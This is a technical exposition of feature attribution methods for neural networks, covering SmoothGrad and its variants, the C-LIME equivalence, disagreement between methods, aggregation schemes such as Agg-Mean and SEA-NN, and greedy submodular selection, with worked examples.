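Noise can also push pixels outside the valid range. With σ at 20 per cent of the range, a mid-grey pixel falls outside it in about 1 per cent of the copies, and a black pixel in half of them. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats these out-of-range samples as a source of noise that SmoothGrad adds to the map, and puts their share at up to 12.62 per cent. The network still returns an output for a pixel darker than black, but its training images contained no such pixels.

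The sample count N controls a different error. If a feature's gradient has variance v across the noisy copies, the variance of the average is v/N. With 50 samples, the standard error is 14 per cent of the standard deviation of a single gradient, and halving it takes 200 samples. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50. More samples bring the scores closer to the gradient of f_σ, but they do not reduce the difference between f_σ and f.

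Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that if the gradient's overall size stays bounded, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. They also prove that exact SmoothGrad scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Their theorem gives this multiple as G/(2σ), where G is the largest size of the gradient, but this is too small. For f(x) = |x|, G is 1 and the smoothed gradient rises at a rate of about 0.8/σ at x = 0. The multiple 0.8·G/σ holds in general. Doubling the noise level σ therefore halves the bound on how fast the scores can change, but the scores then explain a more heavily blurred function.

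The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or IG, most clearly for objects on a uniform background. Guided Backpropagation often failed on such images, though it gave the sharpest maps on other images.

Later measurements are less clear. In *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) altered random sets of pixels and correlated the drop in output with the sum of the pixels' scores. When they replaced the pixels with blurred ones, SmoothGrad had a higher correlation than IG on all five networks, for example 0.444 against 0.312 on ResNet18. When they used the image's mean value instead, IG had the higher correlation on ResNet18, 0.43 against 0.32.

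### Squares, variances and smoothed IG

Positive and negative gradients cancel in SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared avoids this by squaring each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad uses the variance of the gradient across the noisy copies. A standard identity links the three when the number of samples is large:

SmoothGrad-Squared = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

Both variants discard the sign. VarGrad also gives zero to any feature whose gradient is constant, because that gradient has no variance. In the four-feature example, it gives zero to x4 even though x4 always adds 0.15. VarGrad measures how irregular a feature's effect is, which may not match how large the effect is.

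We can smooth other attributions in the same way. Smoothed IG averages the IG scores of many noisy copies of the input, and Smilkov and colleagues found that this made IG's maps more coherent. It takes a lot of computation, since 50 noisy copies with 50 steps each require 2,500 gradients. If the baseline stays fixed, the scores sum to the mean output over the noisy copies minus the output at the baseline, so completeness holds with the blurred function's value at the input in place of the original output.

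Smilkov and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images, which cleaned up the gradient maps too. The maps were cleanest with noise added both in training and in SmoothGrad. But noisy training changes the network, so it can't help explain a model that is already in use.

### The link with LIME

LIME explains a prediction without using gradients. It alters the input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple model, usually linear, whose coefficients serve as scores. Agarwal and colleagues study a version for continuous features, C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. With unlimited samples, its coefficients equal the SmoothGrad scores exactly:

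SG_i(x) = Cov(a_i, f(a)) / σ², where a = x + ε

The right-hand side is the usual least-squares slope for independent features with variance σ². The left-hand side follows from Stein's lemma, which states that a Gaussian variable's covariance with f equals its variance times the average derivative of f. Anyone who can query a model but can't see its weights can therefore estimate SmoothGrad by regression. The regression needs more samples than averaging gradients does, because it has to estimate all the coefficients together. In the experiments, both methods converged with far fewer samples than the theory requires, and SmoothGrad converged faster.

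The result doesn't extend to LIME as people normally use it on images. That version switches whole regions off instead of adding Gaussian noise, weights the altered images by their similarity to the original and often forces small coefficients to zero. In the four-feature example, C-LIME centred on the input gives each of the three copies a score of zero, as SmoothGrad does. If LIME switches each feature on or off with equal probability and applies no weights, each copy gets 0.15, because the other two are both absent in a quarter of the samples.

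### How far methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the scores themselves were not comparable across methods.

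Krishna and colleagues built six measures from these answers. Four compare the top k features of two explanations and give the share that appear in both, the share that also have the same rank, the share that also have the same sign, and the share that have both the same rank and the same sign. The other two are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. The team then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, input-times-gradient, IG and SmoothGrad on tabular data, news texts and photographs.

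On a table of criminal defendants with seven features, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and input-times-gradient agreed closely with IG, but agreement between these two groups was poor. The first group measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, so the disagreement was mostly because the methods measured different things. The share of top-five features in common showed better agreement than the other measures, partly because any two sets of five features out of seven have at least three in common, so the share could not fall below 0.6.

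Agreement was worse on text, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP reached a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large regions, while IG and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels. Two correct maps can have a correlation this low. In a linear model with pixel values centred on zero, a pixel's gradient is its weight, while its contribution is the weight times the pixel value, which is as often negative as positive. If the rankings keep the signs, they can be uncorrelated even though both maps are exact.

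Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of explanations, and in 68 per cent of answers the practitioners said the two mostly or completely disagreed. They were then asked how they resolved such conflicts, and in 86 per cent of responses they either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or gave no answer.

Later work has focused on why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that users treat as interchangeable, but they count disagreement as informative only if both methods explain the same output and use the same features, baseline and way of removing a feature. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method divides the joint effect of interacting features and whether it accounts for correlations in the data. It splits the data into regions where interactions and correlations have little effect,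 so that the methods agree within each region. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, stresses that a single method can give conflicting explanations when the user changes what replaces the removed features.

A more drastic response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so developers can choose how much agreement they want. But two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model, and this approach does not help with a model that is already trained.

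### Agg-Mean and the argument from squared error

In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) average the maps of different methods. They divide each map by its total so that its scores sum to 1, then take the mean for each pixel, and call the result Agg-Mean. Without the normalisation, the method with the largest scores would dominate the mean, since gradients and contributions have different units. For photographs, they keep only positive scores. A map with both signs can have a total near zero, and dividing by it would inflate every score.

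Their second scheme, Agg-Var, divides each pixel's mean attribution across methods by the standard deviation plus a constant, which lowers the score of pixels on which the methods disagree.

They justify averaging with a short argument. Suppose there is a true map t, and J methods return the maps a_1, ..., a_J with mean ā. Then

(1/J) Σ_j ‖a_j − t‖² = ‖ā − t‖² + (1/J) Σ_j ‖a_j − ā‖²

The left side is the average squared error of the methods. The last term measures how much the methods differ from each other and is never negative, so the squared error of the mean is at most the average squared error. The identity follows from writing a_j − t as (a_j − ā) + (ā − t) and expanding the square. The cross terms vanish because the differences a_j − ā sum to zero.

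Under this guarantee, the mean beats the average method but may be worse than the best one. If the true score of a feature is 0.2 and two methods return 0.2 and 0.6, the squared error of their mean is 0.04, while the first method has no error. The identity also holds if t is replaced by any other map, including a wrong one, so it can't show that the mean is close to the truth.

Averaging over methods also assumes that they all estimate the same map. In the example with two investments, the normalised gradient is (0.10, 0.90) and the normalised contributions are (0.91, 0.09), so their mean is about (0.50, 0.50). This average gives the investments equal importance, which is wrong whether the question is where the next dollar should go or where the money came from.

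Agg-Mean did well on Rieger and Hansen's own test. They divided ImageNet photographs into about 300 regions, removed the regions in order of their scores and measured how quickly the output fell. Agg-Mean beat the best single method by 0.5 to 3.3 points on four of the five networks and tied with Guided Backpropagation on the other, ResNet50, at 80.9. The largest gain was on ResNet101, from 77.8 to 81.1. Agg-Var was never more than half a point better than Agg-Mean. Averaging helped less on small images of digits and clothes.

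Averaging also made the maps harder to manipulate. In a test on 100 images, an attacker made tiny changes to each image so that its map resembled the map of a different image. The attack still had a considerable effect on an average of three methods, raising the correlation with the target map by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for four single methods. The attacker knew which methods were averaged.

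### Choosing the weights

Decker and colleagues replace the equal weights with non-negative weights that sum to 1 and are computed separately for each prediction. To make a map faithful, they minimise its infidelity, the expected squared difference between the summed scores of altered pixels and the resulting drop in output. To make it stable, they minimise how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Both measures are quadratic in the weights, so a standard solver finds the best combination. They fitted the weights on 50 random alterations of each image and tested the map on 200 new alterations.

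This table gives their results on ImageNet for infidelity, where lower is better. Grad-CAM, one of the seven methods in the mixture, scores coarse regions of the image using the gradients of a late layer.

| Network | Best single method | Plain mean | Optimised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
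| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain mean never beat the best single method here, as the squared-error argument allows. The optimised weights cut infidelity by 7 to 13 per cent compared with that method. Part of this gain comes from choosing methods separately for each image, whereas each single method in the table is applied to all images. On ResNet18, weights fitted with blurred pixels still gave the lowest infidelity when zeros replaced the pixels, at 2.82 against 3.14 for the best single method, so their benefit was not limited to the way of altering pixels used to fit them.

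There was a trade-off between faithfulness and stability. On ResNet18, weights chosen for stability gave an infidelity of 2.956, slightly worse than the plain mean, while weights that minimised the sum of both measures gave 2.729. The best weights also varied greatly between images, often over the whole range from 0 to 1, and different methods worked best on different networks. Two similar photographs can therefore get maps made from quite different mixtures of methods, which makes the maps harder to compare.

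Decker and colleagues warn that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over into the combination, and recommend a diverse set of methods. A simple model shows why. Suppose each map's error is a shared part b plus an independent random part with mean squared size s². The expected squared error of the mean of J maps is then

‖b‖² + s²/J

With more maps, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. Methods built on the same gradients probably share many of their errors, so adding a fifth one may improve the average only slightly.

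### Averaging over trained models

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce models with the same accuracy but different attributions. Even models that make identical predictions can have different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and traces much of the disagreement between their attributions to the type of model. Averaging over models of one type may therefore leave that type's tendencies in place.

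Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, propose to average over training runs. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different random seeds, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP score (an estimate of its Shapley value) over a dataset, and averages these scores over the models. The variance due to training falls as 1/M. To rank two features reliably, they recommend at least

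M = 2.71·s²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the true gap between the two average scores and s is the standard deviation of the gap between training runs. The number 2.71 is 1.645 squared, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance of the wrong order if the gaps are normally distributed. A gap half as large as s requires 11 models, and a gap one-tenth as large requires 271. Their general advice is to use 25 or more, which they expect to bring the chance of a reversed order below 1 per cent. Under the same normal approximation, that holds only if the gap is at least 0.47 times s.

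For features that play the same role in training, Δ is zero, and no number of models is enough to rank them reliably. Their average scores converge to the same value, but any finite average still puts one of them ahead by chance. Caraker and colleagues therefore test whether each gap is statistically distinguishable from zero and report a tie if it isn't. Most of their evidence comes from SHAP scores for boosted decision trees, so the recommended numbers may not apply to gradient maps of deep networks.

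The average over models estimates what a training procedure tends to produce from a kind of data. In the table with height in both inches and centimetres, suppose that half of all training runs produce a model that reads only the inches and the other half produce one that reads only the centimetres. The average gives each column half the credit, although no single model relies on both. A scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease may prefer this average. A hospital using a model that reads only the inches needs to know that, of the two columns, only errors in the inches will corrupt its predictions.

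The average is an exact explanation in one case, when the hospital deploys all M models and uses their mean output. Linearity then implies that the mean of their IG maps is the IG map of the combined model, provided they all use the same baseline. DASH takes absolute values before averaging, so its scores lack this property.

NoiseGrad adds random noise to the weights of a single trained network and averages the resulting gradients, which takes less compute than retraining. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups it with SmoothGrad and with FusionGrad, which perturbs both the weights and the input. NoiseGrad stays closer to the deployed model than retraining does, but it gives little information about what other training runs would have produced, because small changes to the weights will rarely turn a network that uses a measurement in inches into one that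 uses the same measurement in centimetres.

### Shared credit survives averaging

The four-feature example shows what these averages do to redundant features. All scores are for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), with unlimited samples and, where it matters, a noise level of σ = 0.2:

| Map | Each of x1, x2, x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, any noise level | 0 | 0.15 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.0006 | 0.0225 |
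| VarGrad | 0.0006 | 0 |
| IG | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Smoothed IG, any noise level | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Agg-Mean of SmoothGrad and IG | 0.13 | 0.60 |

SmoothGrad gives the copies zero because the gradient for x1 at a noisy input is 0.6·ε2·ε3, and the product of two independent noise terms averages to zero. Smoothing therefore doesn't recover the evidence that the plain gradient misses. It also leaves the IG scores unchanged. Agg-Mean ranks x4 far above the copies because SmoothGrad's normalised map gives all the attribution to x4. Averaging that map with IG makes IG's ranking worse, since any copy alone raises the output four times as much as x4 does.

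Every row gives the three copies equal scores. Any weighted average keeps these scores equal, and so does Agg-Var, because both compute a pixel's new score only from that pixel's scores in the original maps. Neither can produce a list that gives x1 full credit and x2 none once x1 is present. If random errors put one copy ahead in some maps, averaging brings the copies' scores closer together. Manupriya and colleagues therefore doubt that simple combinations of maps can single out a few features, and instead learn a function that scores sets of pixels.

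Averaging over models can split credit among copies of a feature even when no single model does. Suppose training produces one of three models with equal probability: 0.6·x1 + 0.15·x4, 0.6·x2 + 0.15·x4 or 0.6·x3 + 0.15·x4. Each model relies on a single copy, and its IG map gives that copy 0.6 and the other two nothing. The mean of the three maps is (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15), the same as the IG map of the original four-feature function. Yet removing x1 leaves the original function's output at 0.75, while it cuts the first model's output to 0.15.

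## Re-scoring maps with a learned submodular function

Averaging can't lower a pixel's score for duplicating evidence that another pixel already supplies. Manupriya and colleagues address this with SEA-NN (Submodular Ensembled Attribution for Neural Networks), which uses the maps of several gradient-based methods to train a function that scores whole sets of pixels, and then re-scores each pixel with that function.

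### Set functions with diminishing returns

A set function assigns a number to every subset of a fixed collection. In *Deep Submodular Functions*, Bilmes and Bai (2017) give the example of a function f that counts the colours of the balls in an urn. If the collection is two red balls, r1 and r2, and a blue ball, b, then f is 0 for the empty urn, 1 for any single ball and for {r1, r2}, and 2 for every set that contains b and at least one red ball.

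This function is monotone, because adding a ball never lowers the count. It is also submodular, which means that for any set A contained in a larger set B, and any element e outside B,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

The marginal gain of r2 is 1 when the urn is empty and 0 once the urn contains r1. A function is modular if the marginal gain of each element doesn't depend on what else is in the set. Such a function is a sum of one number per element.

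The four-feature example is also monotone and submodular when its features are switched on and off. The product x1·x2 is supermodular, the opposite of submodular, because each feature adds to the output only if the other is present.

Dolhansky and Bilmes (2016) introduced a trainable family of submodular functions in an earlier paper, also titled *Deep Submodular Functions*. The building block is a sum of non-negative weights passed through an increasing concave function (one whose slope never grows), such as the square root. If every element has a weight of 1, adding the first raises the square root by 1, the second by 0.41 and the third by 0.32.

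A second layer lets related features discount each other. Bilmes and Bai score a collection of pictures by the numbers of squares, triangles and circles in it. With the score √squares + √triangles + √circles, a triangle is worth the same however many squares there are. They compare this with

√(√squares + √triangles) + √circles

If the collection has one square, a first triangle now adds only 0.41, while a first circle still adds 1. The function treats squares and triangles as partly redundant.

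More layers can follow, because an increasing concave function of a monotone submodular function is also submodular. This gives a neural network with non-negative weights and increasing concave activations, whose input is 1 for each element in the set and 0 for each element outside it. ReLUs would have no effect here, because they leave non-negative numbers unchanged, so the network would be linear. Bilmes and Bai prove that each extra layer lets the network represent functions that shallower networks cannot, but that no number of layers is enough to represent all submodular functions.

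### Training the score on attribution maps

SEA-NN starts with three maps of the same prediction, from the plain gradient, IG and smoothed IG, each scaled from 0 to 1. It also makes ten binary copies of each map, one per threshold, with selected pixels set to 1 and the rest to 0. This gives 33 training examples per image.

The method first shrinks large maps to a grid of 28 by 28 cells, so each cell would cover 8 by 8 pixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell's score is the average of its pixels' scores. In a thresholded copy, a cell becomes 1 if it contains more selected pixels than the average cell.

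The scoring function f is a network with 784 inputs, one per cell, followed by layers of 512, 256 and 32 units and a single output. A square root follows every layer except the last. Manupriya and colleagues train a new network for every image by minimising

(λ/2)·‖w‖² + λ₁ Σ_i [f(H*) − f(H_i)] + λ₂ Σ_i Σ_j max(0, δ + max_{|A| ≤ B_ij} f(A) − f(H_ij))

over non-negative weights w. Here H_i is one of the three maps, H_ij is one of its thresholded copies, and B_ij is the number of cells selected in that copy. The constants λ, λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each term.

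The first term keeps the weights small. In the second, H* is a map with a 1 in every cell, which gets the highest possible score because f is monotone. Shrinking the gap between the scores of H* and a real map trains f to add little to the score for cells outside the map. The third term trains f to score each thresholded copy higher than the best set of the same size or smaller, by a margin δ of 0.00001. A greedy search looks for that set by repeatedly adding the cell with the highest marginal gain.

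If the search for the best set were exact, this objective would be lowest with all weights at zero, where f ignores its input. The copy itself is one of the sets being compared, so with an exact search the third term can't fall below δ, and zero weights make it equal δ while making the other terms zero. An earlier version of the objective had a separate term to prevent this. Manupriya and colleagues dropped it because the greedy search is approximate and can miss the best set, which lets other weights give a value below δ. A useful score therefore depends on an error in the search, or on stopping the training early, which they do after 50 rounds.

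The starting weights raise another problem, because all of them are 1. If the biases (constants added in each unit) also start out equal, all the units in a layer compute the same value, receive the same gradient and stay identical throughout training. The network then reduces to

f(A) = h(Σ_{i∈A} w_i)

with one weight per cell and a single increasing concave function h. It discounts every cell for every other cell, so it could not learn that a second red ball is redundant and a blue one is not. In this case the greedy search is also exact, since it simply picks the largest weights, and only the early stop keeps the weights away from zero.

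The published code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms copies under *sea-nn*, uses standard PyTorch layers. Their biases start at small random values by default, so the units may not be exactly identical. The paper does not examine how much the units come to differ.

### From marginal gains to a new map

Once f is trained, SEA-NN builds the new map by greedy selection. Starting from the empty set, it finds the cell with the highest marginal gain, records that gain as the cell's score, and adds the cell to the set. It then recomputes the gains of the remaining cells and repeats until no remaining cell increases f. If several cells tie for the highest gain, the algorithm as printed gives them all that gain as their score and removes them all from the candidates, but adds only one to the set. Finally, SEA-NN enlarges the 28-by-28 map to the size of the image by giving every pixel the score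 of its cell.

Suppose the learned function over four features is

f(A) = √(sum of the weights in A among features 1 to 3) + 0.5·[4 in A]

where the bracket is 1 if A contains feature 4 and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, the algorithm picks feature 1 first and gives it a score of √1.00 = 1. Feature 2 would now add only √1.99 − 1 = 0.41, so feature 4 comes next with 0.5. Feature 2 follows with 0.41, and feature 3 gets √2.97 − √1.99 = 0.31.

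| Feature | Score with weights 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 | Score with all three weights 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sum of scores | 2.22 | 3.50 |
| f for all four features | 2.22 | 2.23 |

With exactly equal weights, features 1, 2 and 3 tie in the first step and each gets 1.00. The method thus lowers the scores of near copies but not of exact copies, the clearest case of redundancy. The scores also no longer add up to f. Adding the tied features to the set one at a time would fix the sum, but which of them gets 1.00 and which gets 0.32 would then be arbitrary.

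The scores are also unstable near a tie. Lowering the weight of feature 2 from 1.00 to 0.99 cuts its score from 1.00 to 0.41. The weights come from the maps, so a change of about 0.01 in a map could more than halve a feature's final score. Swapping the weights of features 1 and 2 also swaps their scores. A reader would see a large difference between two features that have nearly equal attributions in the original maps.

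The actual network can magnify small differences even more. If its units are identical and its biases are zero, its three successive square roots are equivalent to an eighth root. The second of two nearly equal cells then gets only about 9 per cent of the first one's score.

Manupriya and colleagues expect their scoring function to be fairly robust to noise, and support this with a lemma that when the input changes slightly, f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the map. However, the lemma only covers the score of a whole map under a fixed f. It doesn't cover the final scores of individual pixels, and SEA-NN would train a new f for the altered image. In the example, lowering one of the three equal weights by 0.01 changes the score of the full set by only 0.003, but it changes that feature's own score by 0.59.

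The lemma also needs a condition that its proof leaves out. The proof relies on a concave function having bounded slopes, but the square root becomes infinitely steep at zero. A positive bias inside each root would keep the slopes bounded. For one image, Manupriya and colleagues estimated the multiple at 6.54 from a million pairs of random maps, but such maps average about 0.5 per cell, far from the steep region near zero.

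### The results of 2022

The main test removes parts of an image in order of their scores and measures the area under the curve of the classifier's output. A lower area is better. The classifiers were a small convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), ResNet-18 for CUB's bird photographs and Tiny ImageNet, and VGG-11 for brain scans. Agg-Mean is the plain average of the same three maps.

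| Dataset | SEA-NN | Agg-Mean | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| CUB | 4.82 | 4.84 | 4.90 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5.42 | 5.47 | 5.49 |
| Brain scans | 11.11 | 17.24 | 16.78 |

SEA-NN came first on all four datasets, but on the first three it beat Agg-Mean by only 0.4 to 1.4 per cent, and the paper gives no margins of error. On the fourth, the brain scans, it led by 36 per cent. The choice of λ₁ and λ₂ doesn't explain that larger lead, since nine other runs with values from 1 to 100 gave areas between 10.75 and 11.91.

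The shape of the maps might explain it. On the first three datasets, each step of the test removed a square block of 8 by 8 or 16 by 16 pixels. On the brain scans, each step removed the top twenty-eighth of the pixels, wherever they were. SEA-NN's map consists of solid cells, so a step removed about 28 solid squares. The other maps score every pixel separately, so a step could remove thousands of scattered dots, which may do less harm to the classifier's output than solid holes. Manupriya and colleagues could have checked this by reducing the other maps to the same grid, but they report no such comparison. They also don't report a version of SEA-NN without the square roots, so we can't tell how much of any gain comes from diminishing returns.

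A second test added random noise between −0.02 and 0.02 to the CUB images and compared the top 5,000 pixels before and after. The overlap, the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.294 for SEA-NN, 0.269 for Agg-Mean and 0.179 for smoothed IG. Even with SEA-NN, more than half of the top pixels changed. Averaging within cells reduces noise by itself, so the coarse grid may again explain part of the advantage.

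Manupriya and colleagues also compared the maps with regions that people marked as important on 98 ImageNet images. SEA-NN's top pixels agreed best with those regions, but this agreement is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

The improvement required much more computing time. SEA-NN took about 15 seconds per image on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, while IG took less than 0.25 seconds on every dataset. LIME took 13 to 14 seconds with the deeper classifiers. SEA-NN's time hardly depends on the classifier, because most of it is spent training the scoring network, so the method would compare better on much larger models.

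### Redundancy inferred from the maps alone

SEA-NN runs the classifier only to produce the three original maps. The training loop in Ecosyste.ms's copy of the code uses only those maps, and the final selection uses only f. SEA-NN therefore never tests whether adding a supposedly redundant pixel still raises the classifier's output when the pixels it duplicates are already present. Decker and colleagues, by contrast, run the classifier on altered images when they choose their weights.

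Different classifiers can produce the same maps. Take the functions x1·x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The plain gradient, IG and smoothed IG all give the two features equal scores in both functions. Scaling each map so that its largest score is 1 makes the maps identical, so SEA-NN cannot distinguish the functions. But in the product neither feature adds anything without the other, while in the average each adds 0.5 regardless of the other. Neither function has redundant features, yet f would still discount the second feature if the learned weights differed slightly.

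The maps might indirectly indicate which features are redundant. For example, redundant features often have a small plain gradient but a large IG score, because the output is saturated. But training rewards f for giving high scores to all three maps, and the objective doesn't use the differences between them as evidence of redundancy. The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) describes SEA-NN as lowering the scores of redundant features. This is accurate only if "redundant" means redundant under f, and such features may not be redundant for the classifier.

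Manupriya and colleagues assume that the original maps are faithful, which makes it reasonable to combine methods with different biases and to prefer a more concentrated map. A set function also has uses that a list of scores does not. A user who wants the ten most useful cells can search for the set of ten with the highest f, instead of taking the ten highest scores and getting near copies of the same cell. Pooling the maps of many images gives a single map for a whole class.

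SEA-NN keeps Implementation Invariance if the original maps have it. For Sensitivity(a) and Sensitivity(b), Manupriya and colleagues propose extra constraints that force a chosen feature's score to be positive or zero, respectively. The user has to know beforehand which features need these constraints, which is usually what an attribution is meant to find out. SEA-NN does not satisfy Completeness because, even without ties, the scores add up to a value of f and not to a change in the classifier's output. The scores also can't be negative, so the map doesn't show evidence against the class.

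### What came after SEA-NN

No independent team seems to have repeated these tests. The code had one star and no public forks when Ecosyste.ms last indexed it. According to the project's page, *SEA NN*, the first author's research interests have changed.

Later work on submodular attribution instead computed the score of a set from a model's outputs. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a hand-designed score with four parts: a network's confidence when given only the chosen regions, how much those regions differ from one another, how well they match the target class together, and how badly the rest of the image matches it. The method uses an existing attribution map only to divide the image into regions. Its score depends on how a network responds to those regions, which removes SEA-NN's main weakness.

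Chen and colleagues offer a proof that their score is submodular, on the assumption that every added region contributes to the explanation. They need the property for a classic guarantee from 1978, that greedy selection on a monotone submodular function reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, show that the guarantee does not apply to the two-sided score now common in this line of work:

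F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U∖X)

G(X) is the model's response when only the regions in X are visible, and U is the set of all regions. Apart from a constant, the last two parts of Chen and colleagues' score have this form. If region e is the first to join, its marginal gain is

[G({e}) − G(∅)] + [G(U) − G(U∖{e})]

If e joins last, its gain consists of the same two brackets in reverse order, so it equals the gain from joining first. Under submodularity, gains can never rise as the set grows, so all the gains in between would have to be equal too. F could then be submodular only if it were modular, with no redundancy. For the three copies in the four-feature example, the successive gains in F are 0.6, 0 and 0.6. The first copy supplies the evidence, the second adds nothing, and the third removes the last of the evidence from the rest of the image.

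Other recent papers have also weakened the claim. *Less is More* (2025), which shares its short title with the 2024 paper, still selects regions by marginal gain but no longer requires its score to be submodular or monotone. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) describes deep networks as having redundancy among some features and synergy among others. It finds that Grounding DINO is submodular most of the time and Florence-2 almost always; both models locate objects from a text description. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that interactions between regions can break submodularity, but argues that greedy selection still works when returns diminish only approximately.

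## Selecting features greedily against the model itself

Instead of inferring redundancy from finished maps, as SEA-NN does, a method can show the network a few features at a time and record the output. Let x_S be the input in which the features in a set S have their real values and all others have their baseline values, and let G(S) be a score of the network's output for x_S. Attribution then becomes a search problem:

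maximise G(S) over all sets S with at most k features

Axiotis and colleagues consider two scores. One is the probability of the predicted class c, P_c(x_S). The other compares the probabilities of all classes with those for the full input:

G(S) = Σ_j P_j(x) · log P_j(x_S)

This second score is highest when the subset reproduces the original probabilities exactly, whereas the first keeps rising with the output. Suppose a network assigns two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and some subset raises the 0.6 to 0.99. The first score rates this subset above the full input. The second gives it −1.85, against −0.67 for a subset that reproduces 0.6 and 0.4.

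### The greedy algorithm and its guarantee

Trying every set of features is infeasible for most inputs, since there are 142,506 ways to choose 5 regions out of 30 and about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to choose 25 out of 100. The greedy algorithm, which SEA-NN runs on its learned score, adds the feature with the highest marginal gain at each step until it has k features. Choosing 5 regions out of 30 this way takes 140 evaluations.

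The greedy algorithm can miss the best set. Suppose an image contains six pieces of evidence, and G counts how many of them are visible. Region A shows pieces 1, 2, 4 and 5, region B shows 1, 2 and 3, and region C shows 4, 5 and 6. For k = 2, it takes A first and ends with five pieces, while B and C together show all six.

If G is monotone and submodular and G(∅) = 0, the algorithm's k selected features reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of V, the value of the best set of k features. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for all such functions. To derive the bound, let S be the set selected so far. Because G is monotone, adding the whole best set to S would bring the score to at least V. Because G is submodular, the gains from adding each of those k features to S on its own sum to at least V − G(S). At least one of them therefore has a gain of (V − G(S))/k or more,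 and the algorithm picks a feature at least that good, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to V. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k · V, which is less than V/e.

A neural network gives no reason to expect either property. Adding a region can lower the probability of a class, and two regions may support the prediction only together. Consider

f(x) = x1·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.1·x4

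For k = 2, the greedy algorithm selects x3 and x4, because x1 and x2 each add nothing alone. The resulting output is 0.2, although selecting x1 and x2 would give 1.

### Weak submodularity

A weaker condition allows some cooperation between features. For a monotone function, let γ be the smallest value of

Σ_{j∈S∖L} [f(L ∪ {j}) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)]

over all sets L and S for which neither L nor S∖L has more than k features. The numerator adds up the gains of the new features when each joins L alone, and the denominator is their gain when they join together. A function with a positive γ is γ-weakly submodular. Submodular functions have γ = 1. For x1 + x2 + x1·x2, the separate gains are 1 and 1 and the joint gain is 3, so γ is 2/3. For x1·x2 it is 0.

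The proof above changes only in that the separate gains now sum to at least γ·(V − G(S)). Each step therefore closes at least γ/k of the gap, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), which is 39 per cent at γ = 0.5.

Unfortunately, a user can't look up γ for a network. *Streaming Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Dimakis and colleagues, 2017) notes that γ is hard to compute and that a single feature can change it drastically. Axiotis and colleagues call choosing realistic assumptions about such functions a major open problem.

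Elenberg and colleagues applied the idea to Inception V3, retrained to recognise five kinds of flower. They cut each picture into at most 30 regions and looked for the five regions that gave the highest probability of a chosen label. Their algorithm, Streak, goes through the regions once in random order and keeps a region if its marginal gain exceeds a threshold. It tries several thresholds in parallel and returns the best result. The explanations looked about as good as LIME's and took about a tenth of the time. However, they timed only eight explanations and judged quality by eye.

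Elenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's output is in general neither monotone nor submodular, so no guarantee applies to the flower pictures. Even for γ = 1, Streak's guarantee is under 2 per cent of the best value. They consider this a weakness of their analysis, because for submodular functions Streak does the same as an older algorithm with a much better guarantee.

### Greedy PIG

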